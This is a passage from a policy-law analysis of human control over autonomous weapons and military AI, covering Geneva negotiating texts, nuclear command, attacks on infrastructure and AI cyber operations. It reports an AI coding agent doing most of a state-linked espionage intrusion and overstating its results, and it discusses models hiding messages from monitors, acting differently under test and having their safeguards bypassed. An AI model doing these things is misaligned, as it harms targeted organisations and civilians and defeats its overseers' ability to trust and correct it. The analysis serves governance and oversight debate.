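States criticized the new sentence for opposite reasons. Israel feared that the words "provided they determine" would require a human decision for each use of the weapon. The United States said existing law did not require a specific finding of legal compliance and that such a finding was not always possible. Norway and Pakistan thought the same words were too weak. They read them as requiring only that a commander decide in good faith before launch that an attack would be lawful, even if the weapon then operated for hours and nobody could restrain it.

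#### Ireland's proposal

Ireland tried to close that gap. It accepted the reversed order and said that control need not be constant or direct, but added that people must retain both the judgment needed to determine that the effects will comply with IHL and the capacity to act on that judgment "throughout the operation of the system". The Irish delegate said that a decision made before launch becomes less meaningful as time passes, and that states' existing practice already met this standard.

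Singapore considered the proposal impossible to carry out because, in air defence, a person probably cannot think fast enough to intervene usefully when a threat is seconds away. It also thought the proposal contradicted the idea of autonomy. Finland objected that every weapon has a point after which nobody can abort the attack, although an autonomous weapon's onboard software may be able to abort later than a human operator could.

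Norway supported Ireland and offered a narrower reading. Under this reading, if the law requires someone to make a judgment at a certain moment, that person must be able to apply that judgment to the weapon at that moment. The law does not require a new judgment during every second of an interception, so Singapore's air defences could meet this standard. Norway also proposed mentioning changing circumstances, because Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires constant care to spare civilians.

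That reading is sensible, but Ireland's wording does not make it obvious, and a defence ministry would have reason to worry about "throughout". Finland suggested deleting the phrase, but that would make the proposal much weaker against long missions, which were Ireland's main concern.

The United States offered another way to deal with the delay between judgment and attack. Where feasible, states would keep the ability to call off or divert an attack, or to monitor the weapon and intervene. IHL already uses feasibility in its rules on precautions, and the qualification makes sense for a missile three seconds from impact. It is more troubling for a drone built without a reliable data link, because the owner could say that recall was not feasible despite having chosen that design.

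#### Control over the weapon or over its effects

In the ICRC's view, IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, so users must be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. The ICRC presented this requirement as following from existing rules rather than as a new standard. It agreed with Switzerland, Ireland and France that IHL does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself.

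This test is more useful than asking whether an operator is present. A short-range weapon that nobody can recall may be lawful if it can only reach a warship in open water. A drone with an attentive operator may fail the test if the operator doesn't know which buildings it will strike. The test still depends heavily on the commander's prediction, so the ICRC treated several practical limits as a minimum for every autonomous weapon.

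Russia's position, which leaves the form of control to each state, contains no such minimum.

### The practical limits

A phrase such as "control and human judgment" limits what an army can do only if someone turns it into specific restrictions on a mission. The Chair's draft of 1 September listed several such restrictions, and delegations argued about almost all of them.

- The first is a responsible chain of command, with a human assessment of legal obligations. The draft also mentioned ethical considerations, which Israel wanted to separate from the chain of command. The adopted text has no reference to them, as Human Rights Watch reported after the session.
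- People must be able to limit the scale of an operation, the types of target, the duration and the area. This was hardly new. The GGE had agreed in 2023 that states should limit targets, duration and scope, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023). Earlier versions of the current text had gone further, with a defined perimeter and a restriction to military objectives by nature.
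- The July draft also included a limit on the number of engagements a weapon may undertake on its own. The Chair removed it in his suggestions for the September session. He said there was no consensus on whether the text needed it alongside "scale of operation".
- A system may not substantially modify its mission parameters unless a human makes or authorises the change. These parameters could include the area a drone searches or the kind of vehicle it attacks.
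- The last measure is the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon in a timely manner. The United States wanted to require this only as far as feasible, once the weapon no longer served its military purpose. China proposed building in deactivation and self-destruction during development, "as needed".

Dropping the limit on engagements was a real loss. A loitering munition that destroys itself when it hits a target can attack only once, but a reusable drone may carry several missiles. Under a limit of one, its crew would have to approve a second attack after seeing the result of the first. Ireland called the limit one of the few concrete restrictions on how long an earlier judgment could remain in force. Nigeria, Norway, Portugal and the ICRC also wanted it restored.

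Turkey argued that nobody could sensibly set a limit on the number of attacks in advance for an operation with many cooperating platforms. Italy doubted that the limit would provide effective control and thought it might lead to a proliferation of systems. An army could comply by sending twenty drones with one permitted attack each. Limits on time and area, which Italy supported, have the same problem.

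The Chair made the wording of the rule on mission parameters stricter by deleting a phrase that had limited it to systems active in an operation. He considered unapproved changes undesirable at any time. Turkey wanted the phrase back, arguing that a drone needs freedom to navigate and defend itself when jamming cuts its communications. Israel wanted to ban only changes that violate IHL. Belgium pointed out that "a human" could be an employee of the manufacturer, and wanted the authority to approve changes reserved for someone operating the system.

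Belgium was right to ask who the human in "human control" was, because a contractor may know how a software change affects a sensor without knowing that refugees have started using a road.

#### Required or merely suggested

Delegations also disagreed about whether an army had to take all the listed measures. Ireland and Belgium wanted them to be mandatory. The ICRC considered them a minimum, and noted that two were already mild because they required only that users be able to limit or deactivate a weapon. Israel, South Korea, Turkey and Australia regarded the list as examples. Canada agreed that an army did not have to take all the measures.

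The United States took a more specific position, holding that the rules on attacks always require a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and measures that limit harm to civilians. It said intervention and deactivation should be required only when feasible, because they are sometimes impossible. It considered "can" too weak for limits on effects, since an unused ability to limit harm does not satisfy the law. This change would have made the requirement to limit effects stricter than it was in the Chair's draft.

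The Chair avoided specifying whether the measures were mandatory by writing that they "include", among other things, the items on the list, without using "must" or "should". Norway praised this as quite clever because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. The wording helped to preserve consensus, but it gives an outsider little basis for accusing a state of breaking the rule.

### The paragraphs the GGE adopted

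The last negotiations over these paragraphs took place in informal talks. According to the United Nations transcript, on 3 September the Chair presented a revised draft whose paragraphs 34 to 37 covered the human role, and sent the package to an evening session. That afternoon, India thought paragraphs 34 to 36 were in good shape but the measures in paragraph 37 needed more work. Pakistan still had difficulty with paragraph 35.

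A week after the adoption, in den Bosch summarised the result for the committee preparing the Review Conference. The United Nations transcript of his speech gives three main parts:

- a requirement of control and human judgment to ensure compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict
- a specification of how people exercise that control and judgment
- a set of relevant measures

The reversed word order therefore survived. The negotiators also evidently merged or removed a paragraph late in the talks, because the numbering changed. On 3 September the measures were in paragraph 37 and legal reviews in paragraph 38. Turkey's statement the next day, hours before adoption, cited the measure on mission parameters as paragraph 36(d) and legal reviews as paragraph 37. The affected paragraph may have been the separate one on operational context, which the Chair had asked delegations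 on 3 September to accept as a compromise.

Human Rights Watch found that the text still affirms the need for human control and judgment, but that Russia, the United States and others had weakened widely supported provisions. The final version no longer refers to design and development in this field, and it no longer requires predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. According to the United Nations transcript, on the afternoon of 3 September Peru still counted the references to reliability, predictability and traceability among the draft's major achievements. Removing them weakens control because a commander cannot judge the effects of a weapon whose behaviour is unpredictable.

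Human Rights Watch also complained that the scope had shrunk from all international law to IHL alone. This may overstate the loss, because the Chair described the standard as international law applicable in armed conflict. The United States had proposed that phrase, and Norway had said during the negotiations that it took the phrase to include human rights law where that law applies in war.

The legal force of the paragraphs remains disputed. The Chair called control and human judgment a requirement. Turkey stated for the record before adoption that these words create no new legal standard and do not mean constant direct control. According to the United Nations transcript, it also said that paragraph 36(d) allows a weapon to act autonomously within limits a person authorised beforehand, including for navigation and self-protection. The United States had also denied during the week that control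 and judgment were legal rules in themselves.

Turkey listed several paragraphs that use "must", but not 35 or 36. The list was not exhaustive, but the omission fits the Chair's earlier decision to avoid such verbs when describing the human role. A state that wants to treat the measures as suggestions therefore has a good textual argument, though Denmark's view makes it harder to defend. Denmark accepts that IHL contains no explicit rule on human judgment and control, but maintains that nobody can comply with the existing rules without some human involvement.

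### A ship's defences and a searching drone

A warship's last line of defence against missiles is often an automatic gun. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the final two kilometres in less than seven seconds. When the crew expects an attack, it switches the gun to automatic mode, and the gun then detects and fires at missiles without waiting for approval. As the previous section explained, a defensive system can fall under the Geneva definition if it can also attack a crewed aircraft.

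Most supporters of meaningful human control could accept a ship's automatic defensive gun. The crew knows what it is for, can check nearby air and sea traffic before activating it, and can switch it off afterwards. Nobody has time to approve each burst, but the gun's short range limits what can go wrong. In a crowded strait, the same reasoning would require the crew to keep automatic mode off unless an attack was likely.

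The gun also passes the American test, since a person has judged when to activate a system designed for a narrow task. It passes the "context-appropriate" control test too, at least on the open sea. Under "control and human judgment", the crew controls the gun indirectly through the chosen sector and firing rules. Ireland's addition is a problem only if it requires someone to be able to intervene during those seven seconds. On Norway's reading, the ability to shut the gun down when a passenger aircraft approaches would probably be enough.

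The drone is a harder case. If it flies at 100 kilometres an hour for four hours, looking for armoured vehicles in a strip one kilometre wide, it could search 400 square kilometres. An officer may have good information about the area at launch but very little about who is standing beside a vehicle three hours later.

Meaningful human control would require the officer to narrow the mission considerably. The drone could request approval when it finds a vehicle, or search only a small area that soldiers have recently checked for civilians. A shorter time limit would also help. If jamming cuts the link, the drone could return home instead of continuing to search.

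The American formula might permit the full four-hour mission, because a commander could decide that any armoured vehicle in the area was a lawful target and that the risk to civilians was acceptable. "Context-appropriate" control might permit the mission over an empty desert and forbid it over villages, but it leaves open who draws the boundary between the two.

The Chair's draft of "control and human judgment" would allow the mission more easily than Ireland's version. The officer could judge the expected effects before launch and control the drone indirectly through its target list, search area and time limit. Ireland's version would also require that someone be able to act if the situation changed. For example, someone should recall the drone if refugees are reported in the area, so a drone that cannot receive a recall order would probably not meet Ireland's version. It might do so if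 it shut down automatically after losing contact, provided it could not attack in the meantime.

The ICRC's test leads to a similar conclusion without requiring a permanent link. It requires the officer to control the effects of a specific attack, and a vague prediction covering 400 square kilometres is a weak basis for that. Under Russia's approach, the state that owns the drone would decide whether its own method was adequate.

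### Military AI outside the Geneva talks

The Geneva formulas apply to autonomous weapons. Other documents cover more military uses of AI, including planning, intelligence and decision support, but set lower standards.

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and issued a revised text that November. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, not including China or Russia. Endorsing states agree to use military AI within a responsible human chain of command and to have senior officials oversee the applications with the gravest consequences. They also promise to train personnel to guard against automation bias and to provide safeguards, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves unexpectedly.

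The Declaration does not require a person to approve an attack. It is also not legally binding, so its main value is as a standard that governments have set for themselves. It does cover an officer who receives a target recommendation from software, whom the Geneva definition leaves out.

The REAIM summits produced similar commitments. About 60 states, including China and the United States, supported the call to action in The Hague in 2023. The Blueprint for Action from the 2024 summit in Seoul was more specific. It asked states to maintain appropriate human involvement, including measures for human judgment and control over the use of force, and stated that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. Sixty-one states endorsed it, but China did not.

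Support then fell sharply. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating countries endorsed the closing document. China and the United States were not among them. Summits like these can develop good practice among willing governments, but they look less promising as a way to restrain the two states with the largest AI industries.

The General Assembly has much broader participation. In December 2024 it adopted resolution 79/239 on AI in the military domain by 159 votes to 2 (North Korea and Russia), with five abstentions. The resolution affirmed that international law applies throughout the life of a military AI system and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. A 2025 resolution provided for informal exchanges in Geneva during 2026. The exchanges are open to states outside the CCW, but they are only discussions, and neither resolution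 sets a minimum level of human control.

### Human control of nuclear launch

The clearest political commitments to human control concern nuclear weapons, but they differ in what they cover. In 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2024 covered only the decision to use them.

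The difference matters because a leader may have only a few minutes to respond to a warning, and so little time to question an AI system's estimate of the chance of an attack or the response it recommends. The 2022 commitment goes further than the Biden–Xi statement because it requires human involvement in the critical steps that inform the leader, but it doesn't ban AI from those steps, as the ICRC would.

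In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a satellite warning of American missiles to be false. Formal human control at the top would have been worth less if the people below had passed on the machine's assessment without questioning it.

The United States has also put part of its commitment into law. The defence authorisation act for 2025 makes it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress can change this policy and other states cannot enforce it, but it gives American officials a stronger reason to comply than a summit statement does.

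The first version of the Political Declaration, from February 2023, included the same nuclear commitment as the 2022 statement. The version opened for endorsement in November omitted it. The Seoul Blueprint later included almost the same language, so the states that endorsed it supported a stronger nuclear commitment than the November version contained.

A 2025 General Assembly resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications urged nuclear-armed states to keep such systems under human control and oversight. The First Committee approved it in November by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted it in December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the opponents.

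France, the United Kingdom and the United States had promised human control three years earlier, so opposition to it cannot explain their votes. A likelier explanation is that the resolution covered the whole system that detects an attack and carries orders, which nuclear powers want to modernise without giving the Assembly a say. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would improve nuclear decision-making and that people would remain in the loop.

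Neither the resolution nor the 2022 promise is binding, and neither gives other governments access to the software or a record of who made a decision. Governments also have less incentive to comply for the warning and advice that precede a launch order, where AI may save time, than for the order itself.

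## Attacks on civilian infrastructure

No political promises like those about nuclear launch cover power and water supplies. The main protection for these supplies is Additional Protocol I, which diplomats wrote in the 1970s with pilots and artillery officers in mind. The Protocol almost completely bans attacks on dams, nuclear power stations and drinking water. It leaves attacks on ordinary electricity grids much more to the attacker's judgement, and software can now do much of the analysis behind that judgement.

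### What the law protects

Article 52 of the Protocol prohibits attacks on civilian objects, which it defines as anything that is not a military objective. An attacker who doubts whether a normally civilian building, such as a school or a house, is contributing to military action must presume that it is not. The article does not mention substations, but its examples are not exhaustive, and most substations exist to serve civilians.

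Article 54 adds protection for objects that civilians need to survive, including crops, irrigation works and drinking water installations. A warring party may not destroy or "render useless" these objects in order to deny civilians sustenance. That phrase is broad enough to cover code that stops a pump without breaking it. The article has exceptions for supplies that sustain only enemy troops and for objects that directly support military action in some other way. An attacker who relies on the second exception still may not leave civilians so short of food or water that they starve or have to move.

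Article 56 prohibits attacks on dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, even when they are military objectives, if an attack could release dangerous forces, such as floodwater or radiation, and cause severe civilian losses. A nuclear station loses this special protection only if its electricity gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. The United States, which is not a party to the Protocol, does not accept Article 56 as customary law.

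Separate rules protect hospitals, some of them in the Geneva Conventions of 1949. A hospital loses its protection only if someone uses it for acts harmful to the enemy that fall outside its humanitarian work. Even then, the attacker must first give a warning and, where appropriate, time to comply.

A gas-fired power station or a telephone exchange gets no such special treatment and becomes a lawful target whenever it meets the two-part test for a military objective, even if most of its customers are civilians. In 1991 the coalition fighting Iraq bombed power plants, and the loss of electricity also stopped water pumps and sewage treatment. In 1999 NATO temporarily blacked out most of Serbia by short-circuiting its power system. The United States reads the test more broadly than most states do and also counts objects that sustain an enemy's ability to fight, such as oil facilities whose revenue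 funds the war.

The Protocol still rules out treating a whole grid as one target. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) quotes its definition of an indiscriminate attack, which includes any attack "not directed at a specific military objective". An officer who told an AI agent to take down the enemy's grid would have trouble defending the order unless someone had established that each station on the agent's list was a military objective. The definition also covers attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, so an accurate strike on a lawful target can still count as indiscriminate.

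In March 2024, judges at the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for two Russian commanders over strikes on Ukraine's electricity network. They found reasonable grounds to believe that the strikes targeted civilian objects. For any installations that might have been military objectives, they thought the expected civilian harm would have been clearly excessive.

### A substation that serves a base and a hospital

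Suppose a substation supplies an air base and a hospital. The base has generators for its radar and control tower but not for its fuel pumps, so losing grid power would ground most of its aircraft for about a day. The hospital has a generator with fuel for 24 hours. Repairing the substation would take three days.

| Judgement | What software can supply | What remains for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Does the substation contribute effectively to military action? | A map of the power lines and an estimate of how much the base consumes | Whether the contribution is effective, and what to do about doubtful information |
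| Would its loss bring a definite advantage now? | Estimates of backup power and of how many flights would stop | Whether grounding the aircraft today matters to the operation |
| Is there a less harmful way to get a similar advantage? | A comparison with other targets, such as the line that serves only the base | Whether the advantage is similar enough |
| Would the civilian harm be excessive? | Estimates of generator failure, repair time and deaths | Whether that harm is excessive for a day without flights |
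| Has anything changed since the decision? | Alerts about new patients or departing aircraft | Whether to call off the attack |

The third row may settle the matter. If an attacker can choose between military objectives that offer a similar advantage, Article 57 requires choosing the one likely to endanger civilians least. If the base has its own line from the substation, cutting that line would stop the fuel pumps and leave the hospital with power. A planning tool with data on the network might find this option faster than a tired staff officer would, which is a reason to use one.

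If there is no separate line, the officer has to weigh the harm. Suppose the hospital has ten patients on ventilators, and a model estimates a 20 per cent chance that the generator fails before anyone can move them. If all ten would then die, the expected toll is two deaths. Two is only an average, since either all ten die or none do. The estimate also leaves out the second and third days, when the hospital needs fuel deliveries through a war zone. Lawyers disagree about how remote an effect an attacker must consider, although harm to a hospital known to depend on the substation is plainly foreseeable.

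There is no common unit for weighing ten patients against a day of grounded aircraft. The law requires a judgement about what is excessive, and two conscientious officers could disagree. According to the ICRC, some armed forces already use computers to estimate incidental civilian casualties. The ICRC accepts these estimates as one source of information for the commander's own judgement.

The factual columns are also less reliable than they look. The ICRC warns that enemies deceive sensors and that training data can quickly lose its value once a war begins. For example, the base might buy more generators or leave lights on at an empty airfield. When several tools contribute to one decision, an early mistake can also spread. If the first program traces the wrong power line, the program that estimates civilian harm will assess the wrong substation.

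### Why the "by nature" limit matters most here

Besides nature and use, the law recognises that an object can contribute to military action by its location or purpose. A bridge may contribute by its location if an army needs to cross there. Purpose means intended future use, so a hotel contributes in this way if officers plan to turn it into a headquarters.

When civilian infrastructure qualifies as a military objective, it is nearly always because of its location, purpose or use, so its legal status can change while its appearance stays the same. A warship, by contrast, is a military objective by nature, even in harbour. The ICRC bases its proposal on the resulting difference in risk.

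The proposal would therefore have set a red line for infrastructure without mentioning it. It would have barred autonomous weapons from selecting a power station, a waterworks or a telephone mast as a target by themselves, because none of these is military by nature. The same limit would have changed little in tank warfare.

The limit was less firm in the negotiating drafts than in the ICRC's version. In December 2025, the GGE on LAWS included restricting autonomous weapons to "military objects" in a list of measures that states "should" take, but it did not add the words "by nature". The ICRC cites that paragraph as an earlier form of its own rule. This is a reasonable reading, but a government could have answered that a bridge full of army trucks is also a military object.

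The December draft separately prohibited attacks by autonomous weapons on civilian objects. The prohibition adds little protection for a power grid, because it repeats Article 52 and stops covering a substation that qualifies as a military objective.

Restoring the limit on machines choosing targets would not have stopped the destruction of Ukraine's power system, because Russia's missiles and drones have mostly flown to coordinates that people chose beforehand. The limit is useful for preventing a cheaper kind of campaign, in which an army gives hundreds of drones a picture of a transformer and lets them search for matches.

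### Weapons that damage only objects, and weapons made of code

Whether the Geneva text would cover such a campaign depends on its definition of an autonomous weapon. Paragraph 25, as quoted by EJIL: Talk!, requires the weapon to be able to engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life".

The definition probably covers the drone with the picture of a transformer, because an explosion that destroys a transformer can kill an engineer standing next to it. An army could not escape the definition by labelling the drone an anti-equipment weapon, since under the Chair's recorded understanding the test is a weapon's capability rather than its purpose.

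A drone that could only short-circuit power lines would not put anyone nearby in much danger, although a blackout might kill hospital patients elsewhere. The main sentence of paragraph 25 does not specify whose death counts or how directly the weapon must cause it, so one could argue that the drone engages the power line in a way that results in deaths at the hospital. A state that wanted to exclude the drone would have the easier case, because "engaging a target" more naturally refers to the immediate effect of the attack.

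According to the United Nations transcript of 31 August, South Korea suggested adding "lethal force" or a reference to causing death to the text, because the group's mandate concerned lethal weapons. Panama replied that international humanitarian law protects civilian objects as well as people and that "lethal" has no basis in that law. Ireland thought the addition would upset a compromise. New Zealand warned that any mention of lethality would need an explanation that it referred to what a system can do, since a particular use might only destroy objects. The final text follows South Korea's suggestion in substance, and the Chair's statement includes much of the explanation New Zealand wanted.

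Paragraph 25 also requires at least one weapon, which an agent that works only through code might not have. States that count a loss of function as violence could call the code a weapon, but states that require physical damage could refuse to. The first group would still have to show that the code can cause loss of life in the sense of the paragraph. An agent that opens a dam's floodgates might qualify, but one that turns off a city's electricity for a night probably would not.

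One broader option was an ICRC formula, which a speaker supports in an undated extract from a United Nations transcript. Under it, "lethal" would include the ability to cause "damage to, destruction of, or neutralization of" objects. A cyberattack on a substation can fairly be described as neutralising it. The main sentence of paragraph 25 has no such phrase, so people who want limits on AI cyberattacks will have to find them elsewhere.

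### The rules on cyber operations

In an armed conflict, the rules on targets and precautions apply to a cyber operation if it amounts to an attack. In peacetime, governments rely on general international law and voluntary norms. Another UN expert group, with members from 20 states, agreed on eleven of these norms in 2015, and the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by them.

Under the norm on infrastructure, states should not conduct or knowingly support a cyber operation that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or impairs its use in serving the public. The norm covers only operations that are contrary to the state's "obligations under international law", so a wartime attack on a lawful target does not breach it. Each state also decides which infrastructure it considers critical.

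The word "intentionally" makes the norm even harder to enforce when the operator is an AI agent. A government might send an agent into a foreign defence ministry's network, and the agent might then move into the network of a water company that shares a supplier with the ministry. If the pumps stop, the government can say it did not intend this. That claim would be harder to believe if a person had approved each new network the agent entered, but the norm does not require such approval.

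States also disagree about whether data is an "object" that Article 52 can protect. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study by international lawyers of how existing law applies to cyber operations, records their majority view that data is not an object, because an object must be visible and tangible. Israel takes a similar view, but France considers that civilian content data, such as bank or medical records, deserves protection. If data is not an object, deleting a country's pension records might not be an attack on a civilian object, although burning the same records on paper would be. Deleting data that a power station needs is an easier case, because the station stops working and most of these lawyers would consider that effect.

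Countries in the UN working group on digital security, which met until July 2025, broadly agreed that critical infrastructure needs protection from cyberattacks, according to Digital Watch's summary of the talks. More than 30 countries and two regional groups had published positions on how international law applies. Most countries saw no need for a new binding treaty on the subject, but others wanted one to fill gaps.

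The working group ended by agreeing on a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, which began in 2026. It holds plenary meetings and has two thematic groups, one on helping states build capacity. It works by consensus, as the CCW does, so a state that opposes binding rules can keep them out of its decisions.

None of these rules explicitly requires a human decision. The best legal argument for one comes from the duties on people who "plan or decide upon" an attack. The ICRC concludes from these duties that a person must judge whether the attack is lawful. That argument applies only if the operation is an attack and takes place in an armed conflict. Stealing a power network's plans or leaving software in the network for later use meets neither condition in peacetime.

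In April 2025 the ICRC warned that AI tools can find and exploit software flaws and carry out harmful operations autonomously, which raises the risk of indiscriminate attacks and uncontrolled escalation. It recommended that states conduct legal reviews of AI used in military decision-making when that AI enables cyber operations. Such a review would at least require a government to consider what an AI agent might do outside its intended target.

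### State-linked operations in which AI did much of the work

Governments seldom describe their own cyber operations, so most public evidence comes from companies and agencies that detect them. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which describes an operation the company had detected that September. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, but China rejected the accusation.

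The group used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each intrusion, for example to approve the move from scouting to breaking in, or to decide what data to take. The agent sometimes overstated its results and reported login details that did not work, so the operators had to check what it reported.

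Outside researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for them to check its account. The percentage is also hard to interpret, because counting steps gives a routine scan as much weight as the choice of victim. But Anthropic could see how the group used its model, and apart from the attention a dramatic report brings, it had little commercial reason to exaggerate how useful the model was to spies.

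The campaign would have broken few of the proposed red lines. People chose the victims and approved the main steps, so a government could have called it supervised. The 2015 norm concerns damage and disruption, but the campaign aimed to steal information. A ban on AI attacks against infrastructure would not have covered it either, although the access an intruder gains while spying can later be used for sabotage.

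Two other cases from 2025 involved less autonomy. In August, Anthropic described a Chinese operator who had used Claude for nine months as a technical adviser and programmer against targets in Vietnam. The company thought the operator had probably compromised telecommunications providers and government databases. The link to the Chinese state is less clear in this case. In July, Ukraine's computer emergency team reported malware that used a language model to generate some of its commands and was designed to collect documents from Ukrainian officials. The team linked it with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments tie to Russian military intelligence. People had written the overall plan, and the model did not choose the targets.

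All three cases are good evidence that state-linked hackers will let an AI agent carry out long stretches of an intrusion. But because the cases concern espionage, they provide little evidence about how a state would use an agent to shut off a power supply, where a mistake could start a war.

### A ban on unsupervised cyberattacks

The Global Call for AI Red Lines lists the uncontrolled release of agents that can attack critical infrastructure as an example of what governments might forbid. A defence ministry would object that people can't keep up with software, and that a state that waits for human approval will lose to one that doesn't.

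That objection is reasonable when a program is defending its owner's network, because the program has to disconnect an infected computer within seconds and a mistake interrupts the owner's work for only an hour. It is weaker for an attack on a foreign power company, which usually takes long preparation and leaves time for a commander to review which hospitals would be affected. A workable ban could exempt defence inside a state's own networks and require a person to approve the target and intended effect of any operation outside them. This rule would be difficult to apply when a defensive program follows an intruder into a foreign server that turns out to belong to a clinic.

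A rule of this kind would also have to define supervision. Four to six approvals per intrusion may be enough if one of them concerns the effect on civilians, but may be useless if they all concern technical details such as which password to try.

The Athens Roundtable, a yearly conference on AI and the rule of law, held its seventh meeting in London on 4 December 2025. In a closed session, 76 people from 16 countries discussed red lines. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises the session and notes that its red lines had notable support but not full consensus.

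One proposal was to ban the deployment of models that can hide messages to each other in ordinary-looking output. The worry is that agents could coordinate an attack without their monitors noticing. But a developer could hardly prove that its model lacks this ability because, according to the summary, such messages are nearly impossible to detect with conventional monitoring and a model may behave differently when it is being tested. The participants' other cyber proposal would keep sensitive national data and infrastructure physically disconnected from advanced models that have not passed a rigorous security audit. This is easier to inspect because an auditor can check whether a connection exists.

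### A ban on AI control of critical infrastructure

The Athens participants went further for power grids, water systems and large financial services. They proposed that an advanced model could recommend an action but never carry it out without human intervention. They also discussed limits for each sector, reasoning that a single error in energy, water or finance could spread.

This rule would bind the people who run infrastructure in peacetime, not an enemy's armed forces. It still matters for attacks because a model that controls a grid gives an attacker another way in. The Future Society reports that participants argued no safeguard on a language model can resist every prompt meant to bypass it. An enemy who bypassed the safeguards could operate the grid's switches through the operator's own software, and the staff might not notice.

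The participants themselves noted that countries suffer economically when they are slow to modernise their infrastructure, and governments may refuse a limit that they expect to hold back their economies. Engineers could object more strongly that automatic relays have protected power lines for decades by cutting off faults in a fraction of a second, and that a grid would burn if it had to wait for a person to press a button. This does not rule out the proposal, because it concerns advanced AI models and relays follow fixed rules. The proposal would become harder to apply if manufacturers built learning software into ordinary control equipment. Regulators would then have to judge devices by what they can switch off.

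Another weakness is that operators may approve everything without real review. The participants discussed this rubber-stamping in military systems, where they thought outsiders would always struggle to tell real review from a formality. Much the same problem applies to a control-room engineer who receives 300 sensible recommendations in a night shift. The participants suggested monitoring the model's written reasoning and keeping a full inventory of its software components. Both would help an investigator, and monitoring the reasoning might reveal a problem before an accident, but neither ensures that the engineer reviews each recommendation.

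The advantage of this proposal over the others is that a government can adopt it alone. Participants broadly preferred to put red lines into procurement contracts, financing terms and sector regulations before seeking a treaty. For example, an electricity regulator could require human approval for certain switching operations without agreement from Russia or the United States.

### Human approval of each target

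Bangladesh argued in Geneva that human control should extend to "determining the specific targets" and should not end with naming a category, according to the United Nations transcript of 31 August. Delegates were debating word order in paragraph 25. The Chair had suggested "specific group of targets", while Bangladesh, Panama, Colombia and the ICRC preferred "group of specific targets". Bangladesh feared that the Chair's version would let a machine choose individual targets within a group that a person had only described. South Korea thought the change would make the phrase redundant, and Spain wanted to keep the Chair's order.

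The Chair's order remained, but his recorded explanation of the phrase gave Bangladesh much of what it wanted, because a weapon that selects among all the substations in a province still falls within the definition. His explanation settles only which weapons the text covers and does not require anyone to approve each substation.

Russia insists that each state should choose its own form of control, a position incompatible with a common duty to approve every target. Military planners object that approval takes time and needs a radio link.

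That complaint is unusually weak for infrastructure, because substations and pumping stations are fixed and mapped. Only a limited number matter to any one operation, so a staff officer can examine each before launch, and the weapon needs no link afterwards. The use of a site can change, so Ireland's concern about old assessments applies here too. To address this, an approval could expire after a set number of hours.

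The rule works less well for cyber operations, because an agent may pass through hundreds of computers on the way to one control system. An officer could manage to approve the control system and the intended effect on it, but approving every computer along the way would be unmanageable.

### Marking protected sites and networks

The oldest proposal is to mark whatever is protected from attack. The red cross, red crescent and red crystal identify medical services, and Article 56 allows states to mark dams, dykes and nuclear power stations with three bright orange circles in a row. Armed forces can use cameras to look for these signs, and the ICRC suggests they could build decision-support tools that recognise distinctive emblems and signals and warn troops when civilians are near.

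The emblems painted on hospital roofs can't mark a hospital's servers, so the ICRC has been developing a digital emblem. This machine-readable mark would show anyone who enters a computer system that it belongs to a protected medical or humanitarian service. An AI agent could check for the mark at every step, which a human hacker in a hurry is unlikely to do.

Hospitals might reasonably fear that the digital emblem would advertise them to criminals and to states that ignore the law. Ransomware gangs already attack hospitals because hospitals cannot stop working. The ICRC answers that a determined attacker can usually identify a hospital network anyway, while a soldier who wants to obey the law may not realise he has entered one. The design also has to let owners remove the emblem quickly. An army might misuse it to shield a command server, as armies have misused the painted emblem, so anyone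 checking it must be able to confirm who issued it. States would still have to agree on its legal status.

The emblem would do little to protect the substation in the earlier example. Medical services could display it, but a grid that also supplies an air base could not, nor could a commercial data centre that stores patient files alongside military ones. Teaching an agent that it may attack any unmarked system would also be dangerous, because hospitals and dams are protected even without a sign, and a building whose status is in doubt is presumed civilian whether or not it carries one.

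## Whether human approval still controls an AI agent

Most of the proposed limits on attacking power stations and other targets depend on a person approving the attack. That person can judge only what appears on the screen. If an AI agent collects and sorts the intelligence, it has already made many choices that the person may not know about.

### From sensor data to a strike

Suppose a commander tells an agent to find a missile launcher that the enemy has hidden on a lorry in a valley. The agent can direct drones and read radar data, intercepted calls and patrol reports. It proposes a lorry as the target, an officer approves, and a drone destroys the lorry, which was in fact carrying farm workers. The agent could have gone wrong at any of seven points before the officer saw anything.

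| Step | What the agent decides | A possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the order | What to look for | It treats every long lorry with a tarpaulin as a possible launcher |
| Directing sensors | Where to look, and with what | It moves a drone to another road just before the workers climb aboard |
| Merging reports | Which readings describe the same vehicle | It attaches the launcher's radar track to an image of the workers' lorry |
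| Filtering | What to leave out | It drops a patrol's report of people in the back because the report is vague |
| Using its memory | How much past events matter | It raises the threat level because a similar lorry preceded an ambush |
| Asking for help | Whether to consult a person | It sends a second drone instead of asking an analyst |
| Presenting the result | What to show first, and in what words | It writes "probable launcher, six minutes to strike" |

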